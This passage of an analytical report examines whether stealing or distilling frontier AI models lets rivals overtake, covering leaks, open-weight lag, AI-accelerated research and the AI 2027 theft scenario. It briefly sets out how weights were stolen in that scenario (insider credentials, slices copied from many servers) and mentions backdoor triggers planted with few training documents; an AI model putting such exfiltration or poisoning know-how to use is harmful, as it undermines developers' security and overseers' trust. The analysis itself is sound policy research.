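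Distillation gives a rival some of the same benefits without theft, but leaves it dependent on the originator's service. Lohn told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that leaked Anthropic code included a routine meant to spoil the training of models that copied Anthropic's product. A recipient that runs its own copy of the weights avoids this problem, and only its chip supply limits how much training data it can produce.

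Even a developer that did not make a model can achieve large gains by continuing its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. Ettinger and colleagues later tested the result alongside Alibaba's own post-trained version.

| Test | Alibaba's version | DeepSeek's version |
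|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

DeepSeek made these gains without Alibaba's pipeline. The new model was much better at reasoning but worse at conversation and following instructions, which DeepSeek had not focused on. DeepSeek also had a stronger model to use as a teacher. A thief who stole the best model in the world would have no stronger teacher, and would need reinforcement-learning tasks and graders to improve it further.

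After the Allen Institute released Olmo 3, it continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost about $226,000, or 8 per cent of the cost of the original model. Ettinger and colleagues report that performance improved. The institute had its own tasks, graders and software, so a recipient without them should expect a smaller or later gain for the same money.

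People have also improved a model without training it. Kundu gave Claude the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Claude could edit the weights and was allowed 10 to 50 test runs of 64 practice problems each. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 6.7 per cent to between 51.4 and 58.1 per cent. The edits mainly stopped the repetition, by changing how randomly the model chose its next word and how readily it stopped thinking. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely got stuck repeating itself. The experiment shows that a recipient can repair an obvious fault with few test runs, but it does not show that a recipient can add abilities that the original training never produced.

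If AI systems could write good weights directly, a recipient might need no training pipeline. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how Astra wrote, in one reply, the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the computer game Breakout. The network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote or repaired used a method already in the textbooks. This approach works for tasks that someone could have programmed by hand, but nobody knows how to program a leading language model that way.

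Further training also has to keep up with leading models as they improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for these models grows about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold saving from better algorithms. On those figures, a model made a year after the stolen one would be trained with about 15 times as much effective compute. A recipient could close some of that gap by improving the old model, but would eventually have to pre-train a new one.

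### Where the know-how is kept

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security for their RAND study, use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how behind better models. Developers can keep weights on a few protected servers. But a training recipe may exist in a program, in an internal document and in the memories of its developers, who may mention it in conversation, so securing one copy does not protect the others.

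Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one model, whereas a stolen insight may be applicable to every model the thief builds later. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their own language models much more useful, provided they had the compute, data and engineers to train them. This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, because an insight is more useful to a recipient with a working laboratory.

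Some insights are small enough for an outsider to learn from an overheard phone call, as participants in RAND's workshop said of the attention mechanism behind the Transformer. A competent engineer who hears one can try it within days and see whether it works, so small insights pose little of the difficulty that the laser builders had in Collins's study. Others, such as a complete training pipeline, take tens of thousands of lines of code. These are closer to the laser, since many small choices have to be right together and a list of them may leave out the one that matters.

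Large pipelines may become easier to steal if, as Lohn says, companies are writing their engineers' know-how into files for AI agents. He thinks China benefited from stealing blueprints, but that knowing how to turn them into working systems is more useful. He mentions "memory palaces", open-source systems that record every interaction between a person and an AI word for word and organise the records for an AI to search. At an AI developer, such records could include why a run failed and what the engineers tried next, which no weight file contains.

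Lohn doesn't estimate how much know-how companies have written down in this way, and his main example is a chipmaking machine, not an AI model. Records made for a company's own agents may also be written for that company's software and chips. Still, a recipient could give the files to its own agent and ask it questions. The American firms that held German patents could not do this with their documents.

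Banerjee points out that if a developer trained a model on its internal documents, someone who stole the weights could get its trade secrets by prompting the model. A reader of his essay doubted that developers had trained current models on such material. They have a reason to do so, though, since a model trained on a company's methods would be a better research assistant.

A thief who takes only the weights may be unusual. Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company might reasonably protect its weights against much stronger attackers than it protects its insights against. Some thieves would then get the insights without the weights.

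## AI developers who build on other developers' models

The most direct evidence on lock-in in AI would come from a developer that stole a leading model's weights and then tried to build the next model itself. Nobody has publicly described such a case, and as of early December 2026 there seems to have been no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that notices a theft may prefer to keep quiet.

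### Leaks and break-ins

The closest case to a confirmed theft came in October 2026. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October that an intruder was using its internal credentials. It said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, after outside investigators had looked further, it said the intruder had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts, according to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). A second break-in, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. It exposed tens of thousands of files, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

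Fireworks has not explained what "incomplete" means. Since it sells access to open models, the weights were probably customers' own versions of models that anyone can download. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated gang for the October 6 intrusion. Such gangs resell access to AI models and have no interest in building a successor.

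Complete weights have leaked at least twice, though neither model led the field. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran it on a laptop, helped by Meta's public release of the model's code. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and said the model was old.

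### Open weights as a substitute for stolen ones

Thousands of organisations have downloaded open-weight models, usually without the training pipeline, so they have been in roughly the same position as a thief for years. They also discuss their work publicly.

Developers who download open-weight models are an imperfect comparison for those who steal models. A downloader has an easier first few months than a thief would, because the file usually comes with documentation and sometimes with the maker's help. But the downloader starts further behind than someone who had stolen the leading model, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

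Most developers who adapt other developers' models are also not trying to lead. Fireworks (2026) told investors in July that companies such as Uber and Shopify were training and running custom models on its platform. If Uber never overtakes OpenAI, that would not be evidence that adapting others' models locked it into following. The useful test cases are developers whose business depends on having a very good model.

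### Developers that started from someone else's work

Cursor, an American company that sells AI coding software, is a good example of an adapter. By May 2026 it had released two coding models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. PulseAugur's *fireworks ai*, an automated news tracker, lists both as built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, though it wrongly credits them to Fireworks, Cursor's supplier. After a user traced Composer 2 to Kimi, Lee Robinson of Cursor acknowledged the connection and said that only about a quarter of the compute used to make the finished model had gone into the base.

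On that figure, Cursor spent three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot had spent on the base. It also had records of programmers at work in its product, which Moonshot lacked. (According to David, an intruder who obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks found a store of such records.) A developer that adapts another's model can therefore do a great deal of research. Yet Composer 2.5 still started from the same base as Composer 2, and for its next foundation Cursor would need either a better open-weight model from another developer or a pre-training effort of its own. Cursor is dependent in that sense, but there is no sign that copying caused this, since it had no large pre-training programme to neglect.

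Mistral built an early model from Meta's weights but has since trained its own. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the company in Paris in 2023, and two of them had worked on LLaMA. When Mensch confirmed the 2024 leak, he said Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. That training finished the same day in September 2023 that Mistral released Mistral 7B, a smaller model it had trained from scratch. In late 2026, it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

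Besides the weights, Mistral had a cluster of chips, more than €100 million from its first investors and, most importantly, founders who already knew how to make the model they were copying. Gene Amdahl had the same kind of knowledge when he left IBM to build IBM-compatible mainframes. Borrowing let Mistral earn money sooner and apparently did not hinder its own work, though it has not taken the lead on general tests. The case is little evidence of how a thief without such people would fare.

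The clearest comparison is between two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI. In November 2023 both released models whose architecture closely followed Llama's, though they had trained the weights themselves. By early 2025, 01.AI had given up pre-training very large models because of the cost and was building services on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had by then released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with a very rough guess of ten times as many for o1.

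The two companies started from the same design, so the design cannot explain why they ended up so far apart. Money and chips probably explain much of the difference. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022, and it was under little pressure to earn revenue. It could hire well by Chinese standards, paying junior researchers roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Meta had published Llama's design, so DeepSeek did not have to work that out.

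DeepSeek also changed what it had borrowed. A language model consults stored notes on all the earlier text each time it writes a word, and for long texts these notes fill the chip's memory. In 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the notes. The same year it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes attempts like each one more or less likely, according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. The full method also adjusts for how widely the scores vary. GRPO removes the second network that earlier methods needed to predict the score.

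Other developers soon borrowed from DeepSeek. The Allen Institute built Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's GRPO method. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025 with about a trillion weights, used the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 model with some changes. Moonshot trained it with its own improved version of an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) that American researchers had published. A year later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Parts of one published design thus passed from Meta to DeepSeek to Moonshot, and Cursor then built on the result. DeepSeek and Moonshot each copied from others and then became a source for others, which a strict version of lock-in would rule out.

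However, none of them overtook the leading American developers. They also copied designs from published papers and code, and trained their own weights. No developer on record has yet relied on a rival's finished weights for several generations and then trained a leading model without experienced people from elsewhere.

### How far behind the copiers are

Analysts have measured the lag of open-weight models in several ways. Epoch AI uses its general index of test scores, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has also compared open-weight models with leading ones on cyber tasks. Dborin (2026), the founder of a company that sells AI software, averaged the lag over 18 tests in *Prediction*, a June blog post. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under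 threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
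| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | just under 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index, for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Dborin shows how much the choice of test matters. On one popular general index, open models had been closing the gap since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the same calculation over all 18 tests gave an almost flat line. On that date, Raschka put the best Chinese open model three months behind.

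Users' opinions changed more than the scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, wrote that nobody had done economically valuable work with R1. They thought that Kimi K3, released the month before, and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built revenue of more than $65 billion a year. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but a model three or four months behind can be good enough to compete for paying customers.

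Evidence from late 2026 on the gap between Chinese and American models was mixed. PYMNTS reported that the gap had narrowed again, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro's win over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of its questions, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new questions. The gap may have looked smaller before partly because Chinese developers had trained their models for known tests, though American models had also improved in the meantime.

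When a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, measuring China's lag by its best open-weight model makes China look further behind than it is. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Why the lag might stay the same

A lag of three to seven months that hardly changes for two years could come from a developer that only copies, or from one that copies nothing but always has the same fraction of the leader's compute.

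The size of that effect is easy to estimate roughly. If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, as the figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imply, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 10 months to reach the leader's current level. If it still has a tenth of the leader's compute next year, it will still be about 10 months behind. A shortcut that cut the compute it needed by two-thirds would reduce the lag to about 5 months, which is close to the measured figures. This agreement is only weak evidence, since test scores do not rise neatly with compute and the two-thirds is an assumption. Still, lock-in is not needed to explain a steady lag of this size. Epoch AI offers much the same explanation. It guesses that the capability gap between Chinese and American developers has not changed much because the compute gap has not either.

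Epoch AI distinguishes three ways a developer with little compute can try to keep up. It can find better methods or data faster than the leaders, reproduce methods the leaders found, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their answers. Only better methods of its own could take it past the leaders.

A developer that copies a leader's methods perfectly still falls behind. Epoch AI points out that even if the developer knew every detail of a new technique on the day the leader released a model that used it, it would still have to run its own training, which might take three months, while the leader worked on the next model. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, but the technique soon improved beyond o1's level, and OpenAI had a head start on improving it. Researchers also move between rich and poor developers in both directions.

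According to Epoch AI, distillation may cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller models also learn less from it. When DeepSeek trained Qwen 2.5 models on R1's answers, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on a competition mathematics test and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9, against 79.8 for R1. To reason across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs its own reinforcement learning, for which the developer must build the tasks and graders. Epoch AI concludes that even with all three methods combined, developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot catch up, though it does not rule this out.

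Innovating faster than the leaders is hard for other reasons too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek still came up with good ideas, such as MLA and GRPO, but they haven't given it a lasting lead because developers with more chips can use them too.

Some of the lag is a choice. Ergo, which lags by 177 days, comes from Amazon, which has plenty of chips and presumably keeps its best efforts for other products. Epoch AI notes that some Chinese developers may aim for cheap models that are good enough, and that companies switch between open and closed releases as their interests change. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu moved from closed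 to open releases after DeepSeek's success. If a few strong developers stopped publishing weights, the measured open-weight lag would jump, even though nobody's ability to do research had changed.

If copying holds developers back, those that copy more should do worse than those with similar compute that copy less. Nobody has made that comparison. The companies don't publish their compute budgets in enough detail, and none of them would admit how much they copied.

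### Distillation and the reliance on shortcuts

Critics of Chinese developers make something close to the lock-in argument about distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, claims that unauthorised distillation lets these developers make faster and larger gains than they would alone. They can use an American model to write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean their data and grade their own model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of six Chinese companies, according to CyberScoop. But a White House memorandum in April had said that distilled copies could not match the full capabilities of the originals, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting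 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The case that distillation is worthwhile rests mostly on its scale. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that, even divided among the three, this exceeds by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which at Lambert's rate would be less than 4 billion tokens. These figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic caught, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies. Still, the published numbers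 are much stronger evidence of large-scale distillation by MiniMax than by DeepSeek.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody can yet measure how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. The obvious experiment is to train the same Chinese base model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because programming skill is easier to extract or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills customers pay for.

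CNAS offers two pieces of suggestive evidence that distillation damages research. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that "Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a well-developed business in the United States. If Chinese developers get such material from American models, they have little reason to pay local suppliers, who then never grow. East German managers who could order a design from the Stasi had a similar reason to neglect their own laboratories. But the shortage may equally have come first, and developers may have turned to American models because they could not buy what they needed in China.

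The same companies' original work is evidence that copying has not severely damaged their ability to innovate. DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO in 2024. That year, Microsoft's security researchers reportedly saw people linked to the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. The companies might have produced more or better inventions without copying, but there is no way to know.

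A partial test of whether copying does lasting harm began in late 2026. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu AI had postponed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, the cause will be hard to identify, because the Chinese developers lost rented compute and access to American models at about the same time. A laboratory that kept its compute but lost access to American models, then recovered its old pace within a year or so, would be much better evidence that the copying had done no lasting harm.

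## Expert forecasts for theft of AI that can do research

Chinese developers who lose access to American models lose a source of training data and possibly a research assistant. A stolen AI model can write code, run experiments and check results to help develop its successor, which earlier technologies could not do. Tupolev's engineers learned a good deal by taking a B-29 apart, but they had to design the Tu-16 themselves. The recipient of a stolen model would still lack the originator's experience, but might need less of it if the model did part of the work. This is the most serious objection to using bombers and mainframes as precedents for AI.

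Forecasters express a model's help with research as a multiplier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) defines a multiplier of 1.5 to mean that a developer improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so a model that writes code ten times as fast as a person may have a multiplier far below 10. It leaves out growth in compute, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

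The unreleased model in Banerjee's example is a hypothetical GPT-8 with a multiplier of 5, which OpenAI's staff use but customers cannot buy. He thinks a lagging state could leapfrog much more easily by stealing it. He sees much less value in stealing a model that is already on sale, or one that doesn't speed up research. He says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is a sketch of a danger rather than a worked-out forecast. It also leaves out what OpenAI does next, even though OpenAI's research is faster too because it is already using GPT-8.

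### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, follows both sides after a theft. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. Two fictional companies compete, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12 per cent of the world's AI compute.

In the scenario, Chinese spies are already stealing OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The model weights are harder to get, and Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal them, so they pass up the current model, Agent-1, and wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the weights file from each of some 25 servers, all in less than two hours.

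DeepCent first uses the stolen model, Agent-2, to train more efficiently on its chips. These are of mixed types and worse on average than American ones, so training is slow and prone to failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland say fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 is well suited to. Within a month or two, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. In this account, the stolen model supplies part of the training pipeline that the thieves did not take.

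By August 2027 DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. Its AI systems give it a research speed multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. DeepCent's lag has fallen from six months to two, but OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so in those two months OpenBrain does research that would have taken between 20 and 50 months without AI.

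In *AI 2027*, the thieves can't easily repeat the theft with Agent-3. The file is about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain has closed many of its data centres' fast connections, so copying it would take more than three months. DeepCent learns of Agent-3's design from its last spy but has to train its own models from then on. With tighter American controls on chips, the gap is more likely to widen than to narrow. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's writers, describes the result of the theft as "near-parity".

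The assumption of a single theft may be wrong. Developers may come to prefer smaller models that they train for longer, and rounding the weights can shrink a file severalfold, which would make repeated theft easier. A recipient that stole every new model would be a pure copier, and its lag would stay bounded however fast the originator moved.

Russia's spies also steal algorithmic secrets in the scenario, but Russia has no notable AI project. The secrets are therefore of little use to it, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. DeepCent had strong researchers before the theft, and they go on to train their own models. Nothing in the scenario suggests that relying on Agent-2 made them worse at this. DeepCent remains a follower because it doesn't have enough compute, so the scenario describes a lasting lag without lock-in.

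### How much research current models do

Most figures on AI's part in AI research come from the companies. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the best-known one in September. Anthropic had put the share at under 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Agent-2's work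 for DeepCent is close to this last kind, so the low rate suggests that a model stolen in 2026 would have been much less help than Agent-2.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. A recipient short of experienced researchers would have trouble catching those mistakes.

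OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. A team that would as soon lose its agents as 40 per cent of its people values each person with agents at about 1.7 people without them (1 divided by 0.6). These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they are more modest than some others.

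The most thorough outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

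| Measure | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models | 26% |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours that OpenAI's agents finish alone | OpenAI | 46% |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | about 12 times |
| Output per researcher at Anthropic, spring 2026 | A METR researcher, from Anthropic's count of code | more than 2 times |
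| Value of respondents' work with AI, March 2026 | METR, from people's own estimates | 2 times |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | METR, from Anthropic's internal data | about 2 times |

The staff polls deserve little weight. METR called them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The code count has problems too. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that each line was as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. The survey of respondents' own work, which METR (2026) published in May, gave 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier research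 in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

METR's assessment has weaknesses too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train for than open-ended research. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

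Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could give others a roadmap. If he is right, some of the multiplier comes from knowing how to use a model for research, and a thief who took only the weights would get a smaller multiplier. He also called the material commercially sensitive, so fear of helping rivals may not explain every cut.

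Banerjee's conditions are already partly in place. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's acceleration comes from internal models it has not released. Someone who stole one in October 2026 would have had a model that helps with research and that nobody outside Anthropic could buy. But its multiplier was probably closer to 2 than to 5.

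### What the multiplier does to the lag

Suppose a developer's research pace is its base capacity (its compute, staff and training pipeline) times the multiplier it gets from its AI models. The originator has a capacity of 1 and a multiplier of 2.0, so its pace is 2.0. The recipient has half the capacity and weaker models with a multiplier of 1.2, so its pace is 0.6. If the recipient steals the originator's model, its pace rises to 1.0, and it still falls behind, but more slowly.

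Each month the lag grows by 1 minus the ratio of the recipient's pace to the leader's, which is 0.7 months without the theft and 0.5 months with it. The theft also removes any lag that exists on the day it happens. The table assumes that the recipient begins six months behind and can use the stolen model at full strength immediately.

| Time since the theft | Lag without theft | Lag with theft | Lag with theft, if the originator's multiplier rises to 3 after six months |
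|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 14.4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 22.8 months | 12 months | 14 months |

The recipient gains a great deal from the theft, but if both sides then have the same multiplier, it remains a follower unless it has more capacity than the originator. Without the theft, it would need more than 1.67 times the originator's capacity to overtake (2.0 divided by 1.2). Theft therefore decides who wins only when the recipient has between 1 and 1.67 times the originator's capacity. At 1.25 times, for example, the recipient's pace would be 1.5 without the theft and 2.5 with it, compared with 2.0 for the originator.

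No Chinese developer seems close to that range, given how little compute they have. At a tenth of the originator's capacity, theft would raise the recipient's pace from 0.12 to 0.20, which would hardly threaten an originator moving at 2.0.

If the thief and the originator both have a multiplier of 5 but the thief has half the capacity, the thief moves at 2.5 and the originator at 5.0. A third developer with the originator's capacity and a multiplier of 1.2 moves at 1.2. Banerjee's leapfrog could therefore take the thief past everyone except the company it stole from.

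The example exaggerates how fast the lag grows because it leaves out published methods, distillation and hiring. These probably help explain why the measured lag of Chinese developers has stayed roughly steady.

### When the recipient cannot use the whole multiplier

Two developers running the same model will have different multipliers if one has less compute. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain spends 6 per cent of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent on experiments. A recipient with half the compute would need 12 per cent of it to run as many copies and 50 per cent for the same experiments, leaving less for training. With a tenth of the compute, it would need 60 per cent for the copies alone and could not run the same experiments.

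In *AI 2027*, even OpenBrain runs short of compute for experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person, each running at about 50 times human speed, but the shortage limits its algorithmic research to about 50 times the speed it would reach without AI.

In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. At the median rate, a thousand researchers would use $2.4 million worth a day. A thief would not pay list prices, but it would need chips to run the agents, and Chinese developers are already short of chips.

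A stolen model also falls behind quickly. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a thief who took the July model would have been two models behind by the end of October. Competitors overtake one another as fast. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The recipient can train the stolen model further, as DeepCent does, but the originator is doing the same with a newer model.

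### When the originator slows down

A pause by the originator would help a thief more than anything else in the example. If the originator stops all research for six months immediately after the theft, while the recipient continues at a pace of 1.0, the originator needs another six months at 2.0 to catch up, so the recipient leads for a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. A developer that slowed down without securing its weights would risk falling behind in this way, unless the thief's government slowed its own developers too.

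Keeping a model off the market is different, because the originator can still use it for research, but doing so also makes theft more attractive. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to find out what it can do, since Anthropic does not let outsiders try it freely. Once a model is on sale, rivals can get some of the same help by paying for it or distilling it.

For the same reason, a single theft adds less when the gap between Chinese and American models is narrower. CNAS reports MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. If a recipient with half the originator's capacity already had a multiplier of 1.8 from its own models, stealing a model with a multiplier of 2.0 would raise its pace only from 0.9 to 1.0.

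### Who expects theft to decide the race

CNAS fears that each American model that Chinese developers distil lets them "lock in gains" just as AI begins to speed up AI research. Here "lock in" means that the gains last, not that the recipient is locked into following. But in the same report, CNAS expects distillation to make China "an even faster follower", which is a claim about how far China lags, not about who leads.

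Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops and found strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. Dean also assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the staff at leading American companies are passing on secrets. He takes this to be roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, from which the Soviet Union obtained its first bomb design.

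Lohn gives reasons to expect less theft. He thinks the United States is trying to build the most capable model, while China wants its models to be widely used and offers free ones that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services and has limited its purchases of American chips to build up its own suppliers. Its leaders may also fear that a foreign model contains hidden triggers, which researchers have planted with as few as 250 training documents. This fear matters most for research, because a developer that lets a stolen model write its training code has to trust that code. But Lohn also describes mixed motives, and he thinks the reasons to steal are growing as models become useful for hacking.

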